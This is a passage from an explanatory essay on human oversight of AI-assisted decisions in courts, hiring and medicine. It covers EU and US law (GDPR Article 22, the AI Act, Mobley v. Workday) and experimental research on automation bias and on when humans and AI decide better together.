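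Deciding first has a drawback too. Judges sometimes discover while writing an opinion that they can't justify the result they had in mind, and they change it. A language model can write a fluent defence of almost any result, so a judge who makes up her mind quickly and leaves the reasons to AI loses this check on her mistakes. The Colombian court said that judges may not delegate their reasoning, yet it accepted a ruling in which ChatGPT had extended the arguments, because Padilla had already given sufficient reasons of his own.

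Light editing can miss overstatements in text written by a language model. Posner and Saran had the language model Claude write *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a blog post about their experiment, and then edited it lightly. They added a bracketed note disagreeing with one sentence, but left in the statement that judges' departures from strict rules are "essential features" of judging, although their paper leaves open whether GPT-4o was a better or a worse judge. A judge could easily let a similar overstatement through in the reasons for a criminal sentence, where the stakes are higher than in a blog post.

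A judge exercises her own judgment on an AI draft only if she knows the case well enough, and has enough time, to change the outcome when the draft is wrong. The number of words she changes is a poor measure of this, because an arbitrator who has studied the documents may rightly accept a draft unchanged, while one who has not may fix the grammar in every paragraph. The judges in Pakistan reported spending about 16 hours a week on research and writing, or about 37 minutes per case. If AI cuts this to ten minutes, they could spend the time saved on the evidence or on more cases, and a court with a long backlog will tend to choose more cases.

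The losing party usually can't tell how carefully the judge worked. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* describes a Canadian decision that set aside an arbitration award because the arbitrator had relied too much on AI, and asks how anyone could detect this without obvious signs such as invented citations. Posner wants a human to decide even the closest cases, "so we can argue about it", but it is hard to argue with a judge about reasons she merely approved. Courts could keep logs of what judges ask an AI and when, as the researchers did in Pakistan. An appeal court could then check whether a judge had asked the AI for a decision before opening the evidence. Many judges would object, because their deliberations are traditionally confidential.

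## European and American law on human decisions in hiring and courts

EU law restricts important decisions that a machine makes alone, even if the machine is accurate and fair. A job applicant in the EU who suspects that a recruiter merely approved a computer's ranking therefore has a legal argument that most Americans lack. Under American law, the legality of a hiring decision depends mostly on whether the employer discriminated, and less on whether a human or a program made the decision.

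### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them about as seriously. GDPR.eu's *Automated individual decision-making, including profiling* lists three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must let the person ask for a human to step in, give their side and contest the result. Criminal courts come under a separate EU directive with a similar rule.

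Thomas Helbing's *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)* links Article 22 to human dignity because it protects people from becoming "the mere object of a machine decision". Weizenbaum feared the same for patients. Article 22 does not mention empathy, and it would apply even if an empathetic human could not have made a better decision.

The word "solely" in Article 22 seems to let an organisation avoid the rule by having an employee approve whatever the computer produces. The EU's highest court, the CJEU, narrowed this gap in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), which lawyers usually call SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving unfavourable information about her from SCHUFA. The agency told her the score and roughly how it worked, but would not say how much weight it gave to each fact. It was unclear whether Article 22 covered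 SCHUFA, because SCHUFA only calculated the probability that she would repay, and the lender made the decision.

The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, as quoted by Michalsons. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that this depended on how lenders behaved, since a poor score led to refusal "in almost all cases". According to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, the court also worried that if only the lender's act counted as a decision, the agency could treat its score as mere preparation, and nobody would have to answer for it under Article 22. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* adds that the court read Article 22 as a prohibition, so it applies even if nobody invokes it.

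Suppose two hundred people apply for an office job, a vendor's software ranks them, and the recruiter interviews the top ten without opening the other files. For those ten, the ranking is decision support, because she meets them and chooses. For the other 190, a low rank always leads to rejection. Under the reasoning in SCHUFA, their low ranks probably count as automated decisions, even though the recruiter had the authority to interview anyone. This would be less clear if she regularly read lower-ranked applicants' files and sometimes interviewed one of them.

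The rate at which decisions match a score is an imperfect test of whether the decider draws strongly on it. In the English therapy trial, clinicians who couldn't see the program's recommendation still chose the same treatment for most patients, so a court that looked only at the match rate would mistake some agreement for influence. This problem hardly arises for the 190 applicants, because a recruiter who has not read a file has no view of her own that could match the software's output.

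The employer might still qualify for an exception. Guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities adopted in 2018 give the example of a popular employer that receives tens of thousands of applications and may need automation to produce a shortlist at all. An employer with two hundred applications would find it harder to argue that it needs automation.

Article 22 no longer applies in the United Kingdom. Its replacement there, *Automated individual decision-making*, defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. This wording is more direct than "solely", but someone still has to decide what counts as meaningful.

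### Uses the AI Act treats as high-risk

The EU's AI Act of 2024 bans a few uses of AI and imposes detailed duties on others it calls high-risk. The high-risk list includes AI for recruiting and selecting people, and AI that helps judges research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case. Human involvement does not take a system off the list, according to Addleshaw Goddard's summary of the European Commission's draft guidelines. Article 22 of the GDPR, by contrast, stops applying once a human takes a real part in the decision.

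The European Commission's *Employment* and the European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* give examples, which show how the Commission reads the Act but do not bind the courts:

| Field | High-risk | Outside the category or exempt |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Ranking applicants, even if recruiters can override the ranking | Confirming a licence in an official register |
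| Hiring | Scoring applicants' answers to decide who gets an interview | Scheduling the interviews |
| Courts | Drafting the reasoning or result of a judgment | Correcting the style of a judge's own draft |
| Courts | Finding precedents by analysing the facts of the case | Searching a database by keyword |
| Courts | Suggesting text for the decision, based on similar cases | Building a timeline of events from the evidence |

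The exemptions cover narrow or preparatory tasks that do not materially influence the outcome. According to the Slovenian regulator AKOS, they never cover a listed system that profiles people, so the vendor of such a system could not claim an exemption by calling its ranking preparatory.

One particularly sensible exempt use is having an AI compare a judge's draft decision with the file and point out facts the draft does not address, provided it doesn't suggest what to conclude from them. Such a tool might have caught the missing transport in the Colombian case after the judge had formed her own view.

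Some of the Act's boundaries are less satisfying. A timeline is exempt because it only organises the evidence, but someone has to choose which events belong on it, and a judge may not notice if one is missing. A simple points formula like the American Public Safety Assessment may not count as AI under the Act, although it can influence a judge as much as a language model can. The data protection rules would still cover it, because they apply to automated processing of any kind.

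Recital 61, which DATUREX reproduces, extends the high-risk category to arbitration and similar proceedings with legal effects for the parties. The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator would therefore probably be high-risk in Europe. The recital also contains the Act's clearest statement about judges, which is that AI may support them but "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity". Recitals help courts interpret a law, but they do not create duties on their own. No article of the Act expressly bans an AI judge, so anyone challenging one would also have to rely on other law, such as Article 22 of the GDPR or the right to a fair trial.

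### What a human overseer must be able to do

The European Commission's *Article 14* sets out the Act's requirements for human oversight. A provider must design a high-risk system so that the people who oversee it can do five things:

1. Understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions.
2. Remain aware of automation bias.
3. Interpret its output correctly.
4. Decide not to use it in a particular case, or override it.
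5. Stop it.

The employer or court that uses the system must then assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it, not just give them the option to reject its output. If enforced, this requirement would rule out the Polish arrangement in which managers discouraged advisers from changing the algorithm's classifications.

But all five points concern what overseers are *able* to do. A recruiter could be fully able to override the ranking and never do so, and Article 14 sets no minimum number of errors she must catch. It requires two people to separately confirm a match when AI identifies someone from a distance by their face, with exceptions for police and border control, but it doesn't require a second person when AI recommends rejecting a job applicant.

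The second point, awareness of automation bias, is also weak. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) questions whether the law should ask for awareness instead of regulating the risk itself, and notes that the causes of the bias include the system's design and the setting in which people use it. A recruiter with four minutes for five CVs may know about automation bias and still have no time to correct for it. Participants in Gaudeul's experiment for the Commission followed a discriminatory AI even after an explicit warning, which suggests that this objection is right.

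The Act bans the use of AI to infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons, and the Commission considers that the ban covers job applicants. An employer could not avoid the ban by having a human review the results. The legislators doubted that these systems work reliably across individuals and cultures. They also pointed to the imbalance of power between employers and workers, a reason that would still apply if the systems became accurate.

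The ban covers only inferences from biometric data such as faces and voices. A program that analyzed a candidate's voice for signs of anxiety during an interview would violate it, but one that analyzed only the transcript probably would not. The ban also does not apply to therapy sessions, in which Illinois forbids any use of AI to detect emotions.

### What is in force in December 2026

Most of these duties do not apply yet. The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but a week earlier the EU published *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), which postponed them. The regulation is part of a package known as the digital omnibus. The legislators said they delayed the rules because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities.

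| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Article 22 of the GDPR | May 2018 |
| Ban on emotion recognition at work | 2 February 2025 |
| High-risk rules for hiring and courts, including Article 14 | 2 December 2027 |
| The same rules, for older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

Other systems already on the market before December 2027 must comply only if their design changes significantly after that date. A private employer that keeps an old ranking program unchanged could therefore avoid Article 14 indefinitely, though not Article 22. Software firms update their products often, so perhaps few systems will stay exempt for long, but the rule gives firms a reason to leave a flawed design unchanged.

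The omnibus did not change the wording of Article 14, but it softened a separate duty to train staff who use AI. Organisations must now support their staff in developing their knowledge, but don't have to guarantee any particular level.

### Who rejected Derek Mobley?

The United States has no general equivalent of the GDPR's Article 22. For courts, the limits come from rulings such as *Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let a secret risk score inform a sentence but not determine it. In hiring, people mainly rely on anti-discrimination laws, and the most important test case is *Mobley v. Workday*.

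Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, sued the software company Workday in 2023. He says its software blocked him from more than a hundred jobs before employers considered him (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening*, 2026). One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he had applied. In 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the case proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent, because they had allegedly handed it their traditional job of screening applicants. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) reports that the court again refused to dismiss claims in June 2026.

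No court has yet decided whether the software discriminated. The current dispute is about who can sue together. In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed people to join a collective claim for age discrimination, and more than 15,000 have done so. Mobley's side also wants class actions over race, sex, age and disability, which could cover millions of applicants. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes two filings of 10 November in which Workday opposes the class actions and asks Lin to break up the age collective. She will hear both sides on 9 March 2027.

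Workday uses the human in the loop as a legal defence, calling itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It argues that the court would have to examine each job separately because each employer switches on and configures the features, and recruiters and hiring managers decide whom to reject. The EU court did not accept that a similar division of labour put SCHUFA's scores outside Article 22, but it was interpreting a law about automated decisions, whereas Lin has to apply American rules on discrimination, agency and group lawsuits.

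Workday also argues that there is no evidence its AI scored most of the 15,000 applicants. They reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled one of the disputed features and from nearly 500 that had not. That comparison is weak evidence for or against bias, since most applications are unsuccessful at any employer. Detecting bias would require comparing rejection rates for older and younger applicants with similar qualifications, and according to Workday the data in the case do not include age. The argument about who was scored is stronger, because applicants have little basis for complaining of unfair assessment if the software never assessed them, but they usually can't find out whether it did.

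Since 1 October 2026, Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims, according to Mills (2026) in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*.

### California, Colorado and the value of a reviewer

One of the two sets of rules California adopted in 2025 came from the state's Civil Rights Council. It applied existing discrimination law to automated systems in employment from 1 October 2025, including systems that only help a human decide. Employers must keep the relevant data for four years, and a vendor that screens applicants for an employer can count as its agent. The rules do not require a human reviewer, and a person's approval is no defence if a ranking unlawfully disadvantages older applicants.

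The other rules come from the state's privacy agency and apply from 1 January 2027 to employers that use automated hiring decisions. Larger businesses will have to tell applicants about the technology, explain on request how it affected them and, with some exceptions, let them opt out. These duties apply only if the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. To avoid them, an employer needs a human who knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

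This definition of a human in the loop is better than most because it covers what the person does as well as what they are allowed to do. The recruiter who never opened 190 files would not meet it. She might meet it by spending a minute on each file, and her employer would then owe the applicants no notice, explanation or way to opt out under these rules, though it isn't clear that the applicants would be better off.

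Colorado's 2024 AI law would have required employers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI that was a substantial factor in hiring, and to offer rejected applicants an appeal with human review where technically feasible. In August 2025 the legislature postponed its start from February to June 2026. In 2026 legislators moved to replace it with a narrower law, due to start in January 2027, that focuses on telling people about automated decisions and letting them seek human review of unfavorable ones. Both versions rely on human review mainly after a rejection, when the applicant can point out the software's errors.

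Since 2023, New York City has required employers to publish bias audits of hiring software, but only if the software substantially assists or replaces human discretion. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers for *Null Compliance* (2024) and found audits from 18. Some of the others may not have used such software. Because employers judge for themselves whether their software meets that condition, outsiders could not tell who was breaking the law.

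### Green's objection to human oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green of the University of Michigan examined 41 such policies. Some restricted fully automated decisions, some required that officials keep their discretion, and some required "meaningful" human involvement. Green argued that all three approaches assume people can notice and correct an algorithm's mistakes, and that research mostly finds they can't do this reliably.

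He thought such rules could be worse than useless. An agency that wants to buy a doubtful system can answer its critics by promising that a human will check every decision. The promise makes the system look safe, and when the system fails, the agency and the vendor can blame the official who was supposed to catch the mistake. The economist Johannes Walter similarly complains in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that "too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea".

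Green would require an agency to show, before adopting an algorithm, that it is suitable for the decision at all, and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the agency's case and could refuse adoption. A court that wanted to use a risk score would have to test whether judges who see the score make better decisions, as the researchers in Dane County did. Saying that judges may ignore the score would not be enough. The Dane County result would have given little support for adoption.

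The AI Act requires a provider to assess a high-risk system before selling it. For hiring and courts, the provider normally does this assessment itself, and nobody has to show that overseers catch errors in practice. Public bodies must also assess a high-risk system's effects on people's rights before using it, but private employers generally don't have to.

The experiments on recruiters and judges mostly support Green's view of human oversight, but they don't show that it never works. In the study by Angelova and colleagues, about one judge in ten improved on the algorithm by overriding it. Green's proposal also has a drawback, because it requires proof that the new arrangement works but not that the old one did. Utah's judges released few people without cash bail until they saw a risk score. If the state had waited for conclusive evidence, the judges would have continued as before, although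 nobody had shown that their unaided decisions were good. A randomised trial on some cases is a reasonable way to get the evidence without committing to the system.

### What a named person is for

Having a named person involved in a decision may be worthwhile even if it makes the decision no more accurate, because that person can give reasons, hear an appeal and take responsibility. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* ties oversight to an organisation's accountability and to the protections of the people affected, and treats the overseer as one part of a larger decision process. On this view, Green's evidence that people miss errors is a reason not to rely on them to catch errors, but not a reason to do without someone who answers for the result. The job seekers in Wang's experiment seemed to agree, since they did not value a right to human reconsideration more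 highly when the system made more mistakes.

Putting a person's name on a decision does not guarantee any of these benefits. A recruiter who approved a ranking without reading it can only invent reasons for it afterwards. Responsibility can also fall on the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls an operator who takes the blame for a system they barely control a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash. Disciplining a recruiter for missing one bad rejection in a thousand would do little to make the vendor fix its software.

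An appeal avoids some of these problems because the reviewer starts with a specific complaint. Article 22's right to contest a decision and Colorado's right to human review both work this way. If one in twenty of the 190 rejected applicants asked for a review, the recruiter would have nine or ten files to read, and each might come with an explanation of what the software had missed. She could give each file far more attention than if she had to read all two hundred. But applicants will only ask if they know that software ranked them and have some idea why it ranked them low, so a right to appeal is of little use unless employers also have to tell them this.

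## When a person with AI decides better than either alone

Complementarity means that a human and an AI together decide better than either does alone. This is a demanding standard, because a judge can decide better with a risk score than without it and still do worse than the score would by itself. A recruiter who reviews an appeal against a computer's ranking helps the applicant only if she can tell a wrong ranking from a right one. Judges with risk scores and clinicians with treatment recommendations also need to be able to tell when the AI is wrong.

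### The arithmetic of overrides

Suppose each decision is a yes or a no, one answer is right, and a human either accepts the AI's answer or overrides it. Accepting changes nothing, so only the overrides can make the pair more or less accurate than the AI:

joint accuracy = AI's accuracy + share of cases where an override corrects an error − share of cases where an override spoils a right answer.

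Take 100 cases and an AI that is right in 85 of them. Two reviewers each override it 20 times:

| | Errors corrected | Right answers spoiled | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer | 6 | 14 | 85 + 6 − 14 = 77 |
| Second reviewer | 12 | 8 | 85 + 12 − 8 = 89 |

When there are two options, a person working with an AI decides better than the AI alone only if more than half of the person's overrides are right. With three or more options, an override can replace one wrong answer with another, so the overrides that correct the AI's errors only have to outnumber those that replace a right answer with a wrong one. If the person is more accurate than the AI, the pair must also beat the person's unaided accuracy, so the AI's advice must lead the person to abandon more wrong answers than right ones.

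Getting more than half of overrides right is hard when most of the AI's answers are already correct. Someone who overrode this AI 20 times at random would correct about 3 errors and spoil 17 right answers, lowering accuracy from 85 to 71 per cent. The second reviewer had to find 12 of the AI's 15 errors. The task also gets harder as AI improves. An AI that is right in 98 of 100 cases leaves only two errors to find, and a person who corrected both but wrongly overrode three other answers would still lower accuracy. By this arithmetic, Dell'Acqua's recruiters with the 85 per cent AI must have spoiled about eleven more answers per hundred than they corrected.

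Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, prove the condition formally and apply it to seven medical studies. In each study, clinicians made a diagnosis, saw the AI's, and then made a final decision. Two of the studies turned out very differently:

| | Knee scans | Bowel lesions |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians alone | 76% | 77% |
| AI alone | 80% | 73% |
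| AI errors corrected | 203 | 1,199 |
| Right AI answers spoiled | 249 | 424 |
| Share of overrides that were right | 45% | 74% |
| Clinicians with AI | 77% | 80% |

In three of the seven studies, clinicians working with AI did better than either alone. In all three, the clinicians on their own had been slightly more accurate than the AI. In the other four, the AI was more accurate. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap" and suggest that people stop correcting an AI that is usually better than they are. The knee scans don't fit that explanation well, because the radiologists relied on the AI too little. When a radiologist's first answer was wrong and the AI's was right, the radiologist kept the wrong answer in 238 of 284 cases.

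### What the pooled experiments show

The usual baseline for this question is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI scored 0.64 standard deviations higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than either people or AI alone, whichever did better.

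A person with AI performed 0.27 below the better of the two alone when choosing from a fixed set of options, but 0.19 above it when creating something, such as a text or an image. The gain could be due to chance, because it rests on only 34 results, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Choosing a treatment, a new employee or a form of bail is a task of the first kind, while drafting a judgment is closer to the second.

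Whether the human or the AI was better at the task mattered even more. When the human was better, the pair outperformed the human alone by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from a single set of experiments. In detecting fake hotel reviews, the AI was 73 per cent accurate, compared with 55 per cent for people alone and 69 per cent for people with the AI. In identifying birds, the AI was again 73 per cent accurate, but people reached 81 per cent alone and 90 per cent with the AI. This is probably because people who can identify birds can also tell when the AI is wrong, while people who can barely recognise a fake review have little basis for disagreeing with the AI.

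*Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the experiments from 2022 and 2023, taken separately, showed no overall loss or gain. A newer analysis does not support reading this as a sign that people were learning to work with AI or that AI was getting easier to work with. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) had AI agents find and read the research on generative AI, and had included 420 papers by October 2026. People with AI did 0.53 better than people alone. In the 171 results that also measured the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

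The AI agents may have made mistakes that the researchers' small checks did not catch, and the 171 results come from only 54 experiments. The comparison is also slightly unfair to the pair, because choosing the higher of the two measured solo scores tends to favour one raised by luck. Removing outlying experiments reduced the loss to 0.20. Pairs did better when the human and the AI handled different parts of a task, though the researchers did not randomly assign this division of work across experiments.

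Where the law forbids AI from deciding alone, a court or clinic may care more about whether a person decides better with AI than without it, and both analyses suggest that people usually do. But the average result counts against the argument that human review makes the AI's decisions more accurate.

### Following too readily and not readily enough

*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes two kinds of error caused by automation bias, which means going along with a machine despite contrary evidence. In an error of commission, a psychologist acts on bad advice, such as by accepting the software's diagnosis of depression when the patient has described weeks of mania. In an error of omission, she fails to do something, such as ask about suicide, because the software didn't prompt her.

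Qazi, Ali and colleagues ran the trial of trained doctors that the Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy cites. They published it in 2026 and titled an early version *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The 44 physicians, all in Pakistan, had taken a 20-hour course that covered evaluating AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70 per cent consulted them. For a random half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those physicians scored 73 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, and the others scored 85 per cent. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval from 8 to 20.

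Bad advice still misled some physicians who had taken the course. The trial can't show whether the course helped, because every participant had taken it. The 14-point gap overstates automation bias, because part of it comes from the correct advice that the comparison group could consult.

In an American study, *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) asked 259 clinicians to treat patients described in written cases. On the judgements that the AI tended to get wrong, clinicians chose the right treatment 62 per cent of the time without AI but only 50 per cent of the time when they saw its predictions.

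Experience only partly protects people from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which radiologists rated mammograms after seeing what they believed was an AI's suggestion. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80 to 20 per cent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82 to 46 per cent among very experienced ones.

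People also make the opposite mistake. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to distrust and override an algorithm's advice, even after learning that it is more accurate. Medical Economics reports that about three quarters of studies on the subject find it, and that it is strongest among highly trained experts. It could help explain a well-known trial, also covered in *Augmentation or erosion?*, in which GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent on diagnostic cases. Doctors who could consult it scored 76 per cent, barely more than the 74 per cent of doctors who couldn't. (They may also have asked it the wrong questions.)

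Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, measured how people responded when an AI contradicted their answer, using ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and predicting rearrest. People switched to the AI's answer only 34 per cent of the time when it was right, and kept their own 80 per cent of the time when the AI was wrong.

These averages allow a rough estimate of how overriding the AI affects accuracy, though they combine very different tasks. In 100 cases, the AI was right in 77. It disagreed with the person and was right in about 21 cases, and disagreed and was wrong in about 13. People rejected about 14 of those 21 right answers and corrected about 10 of the 13 errors, which left them right in roughly 73 cases, four fewer than the AI. This shows that people can resist most bad advice and still lose accuracy by overriding.

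The two tendencies are compatible, since people seem to keep an answer they have already settled on but take the AI's if they haven't settled on one. Urging everyone to trust AI more would lead them to reject less good advice but accept more bad advice, and urging them to trust it less would do the reverse. Accuracy improves reliably only if people get better at telling good advice from bad, or if the work is organised to make this easier.

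### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

The Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy and at least one federal judge favour forming a view before consulting AI, so that the person has a view of their own to compare with the AI's answer. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research that supports part of this reasoning. People, including physicians, deferred more when they saw the AI's recommendation first.

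People who defer less to AI do not always make better decisions. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues randomly assigned 70 American doctors to see an AI's analysis either before or after giving their own. In both groups, the AI then compared the two analyses and criticised each diagnosis. Doctors scored 75 per cent without AI, 82 per cent when they gave their analysis first and 85 per cent when they saw the AI's first. The difference between the two groups could be due to chance, but the doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored about nine points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps.

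This makes sense because the AI alone averaged 87 per cent. When the AI is that good, people who decide first mainly risk becoming attached to a worse answer. Deciding first should help most when the human is the stronger judge or when the AI's errors are particularly harmful.

Everett and colleagues also found that doctors influenced the AI. When the AI was given a doctor's three initial diagnoses before writing its own list, all three appeared in that list in 48 per cent of the cases they checked, compared with 3 per cent when the AI went first. A therapist who types in her theory and asks for a second opinion may mostly get her own opinion back. She could avoid this by giving the AI only the facts of the case.

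Berger and colleagues propose that a human and an AI each decide without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second human breaks the tie. Suppose each human is right 75 per cent of the time, the AI is right 85 per cent of the time, and their errors are unrelated. In 100 cases, the first human and the AI are both right in about 64. The second human correctly breaks the tie in about 8 cases where only the first human was right and 16 where only the AI was right. The total is about 88 correct decisions, more than either human or the AI would achieve alone.

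In practice, a case that misleads the AI often misleads people too. The tie-breakers rejected wrong AI answers only 47 per cent of the time. But they sided with right ones 71 per cent of the time, and right ones were more common. The method beat ordinary AI advice in all ten data sets, by about 4.5 points on average. The researchers calculated the gain by combining answers people had already given, so nobody has yet shown that the method works as well in a busy clinic.

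It also needs a second person in 22 to 49 per cent of cases. For a bail decision, that person would be a second judge. If she saw only the file, she might outvote the only judge who had listened to the defendant.

Related errors also cause trouble in ordinary advice. If a recruiter and an AI both like an applicant because of the same famous employer on the CV, the AI's agreement adds very little, but she may count it as independent confirmation. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) shows mathematically that a more capable AI can make the pair less accurate when the evidence overlaps a lot and people make this mistake. An interviewer who has learned something that isn't on the CV has more to contribute.

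### Giving information without a recommendation

The AI can also lay out the evidence and leave the conclusion to the human. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) had 290 people judge whether a theme was present in a set of 16 words, with help from an AI that was right 70 per cent of the time. Some saw a recommendation, while others could only explore the evidence for and against.

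Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but the kinds of errors did. People who saw recommendations needed less evidence before they said that a theme was present, and knowing more about the subject did not prevent this shift. People who had AI support without a recommendation kept much the same standard as those with no AI, but took 49 seconds per puzzle, compared with 29 for people who saw only a recommendation.

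Results from a word puzzle may not apply to judges. But if a recommendation led judges to call someone dangerous on less evidence, they would jail more people unnecessarily, and a study that measured only overall accuracy could miss the increase. A court could test for this effect by showing some judges the risk score without the recommendation that normally comes with it.

Removing recommendations also has a drawback, because a summary alone gives clinicians no opposing view to consider. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of medical emergencies, several clinicians reported that a recommendation that contradicted their initial decision had made them reconsider.

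### Passing on the uncertain cases

An AI could also give advice only when it is likely to be right and leave the other cases to the human. In theory, this removes the worst advice and lets people focus on the cases that need their attention. This approach depends on the AI predicting when its advice is likely to be wrong, and on people deciding the remaining cases as they would have without AI.

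Jabbour and colleagues tested the second assumption by replacing the AI's wrong predictions, for some clinicians, with a message that "the model defers to you". These clinicians' accuracy partly recovered, but they left more patients who needed treatment untreated. They may have taken the missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong, even though they had all ticked a box confirming that it might mean anything. The researchers also chose which predictions to hide by looking up the right answers, which a system in real use can't do.

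Showing the AI's suggestion in doubtful cases seems worse. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people answering questions on which the AI had low confidence adopted its suggestion 77 per cent of the time when it was right and 61 per cent when it was wrong.

A compromise is to show the advice and mark it as doubtful. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested this with 72 AI-trained physicians, who received ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, half of which contained planted errors. Some also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three other language models. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (interval 1.4 to 13.9). However, planted errors may be unusually easy for other models to spot. If language models tend to make the same natural mistakes,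 the light could be green for wrong advice.

### An AI that argues back

The last design has the AI argue against the human's choice. People often play devil's advocate badly, because they struggle to argue for something they don't believe and colleagues find them tiresome. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) describes an experiment in which a language model challenged groups predicting risk. The groups examined the information more carefully, and under some conditions their decisions improved.

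The effect may be small. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), junior members of groups felt less alone in disagreeing when an AI disagreed too, but some doubted that the result justified the effort. An AI that disagrees could still be useful on a hiring panel where nobody wants to contradict the manager.

An AI that always objects gives no information by objecting. Its argument will be just as fluent when a judge is right as when the judge is wrong. The objections improve decisions only if they lead people to change more wrong decisions than right ones, which depends on whether people can tell a good argument from a bad one. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) summarises research that found explanations can make people rely more on AI answers, whether those answers are right or wrong.

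In a variation, the AI lists reasons why its *own* answer may be wrong. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites studies in which this reduced overreliance compared with explanations that only supported the answer. This version seems more promising for a court, because it gives a judge who is inclined to accept a recommendation something specific to check.

### When nobody has the answer key

All of these comparisons require tasks with right answers, which some legal work has. A default judgment, for example, is a ruling against someone who never responded to a lawsuit, and a reviewer can check in the file whether the other side met each legal requirement. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people with an AI assistant generally did better than people or the AI alone, and they caught most of the AI's mistakes.

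Sentencing is different because people disagree about what makes a sentence right. Suppose an AI trained on past sentences suggests 20 months for an eighteen-year-old, and the judge gives him 12. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) defines complementarity in terms of errors measured against the truth, so we would have to count this override as a correction or a mistake. If past sentences are the standard, it is a mistake by definition, even if past judges were too harsh. If the standard is whether he offends again, the test leaves out how much he was to blame, and Virginia's judges were lenient with young people probably because they thought them less to blame. A panel of experienced judges could vote on the right sentence, but then the test would measure agreement with the panel.

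The same problem arises with the goals of therapy. An AI might suggest that a depressed woman aim to return to work, while she would rather repair her relationship with her daughter. A trial could measure which goal lowers her depression score more, but it couldn't establish which one she should want. If she explains what matters to her and her therapist overrides the AI for that reason, it would be odd to ask whether the override was accurate.

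Accuracy still matters for parts of these decisions. A court can test how well a judge and an AI predict reoffending, and separately ask the judge how much risk justifies another month in prison. The researchers in Dane County similarly calculated results for many different views of how bad an unnecessary cash bail is, but they could not calculate which view was correct.

People may rarely override an AI even if it does not improve their decisions. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), people read advice from several AI advisers on questions that involved values, then chose advisers for new tasks. Their preferences shifted towards advisers that recommended the decisions their own values favoured. A judge who could choose her AI this way might pick one that shared her views on punishment. She would then seldom override it, and her sentences might be no better than before.
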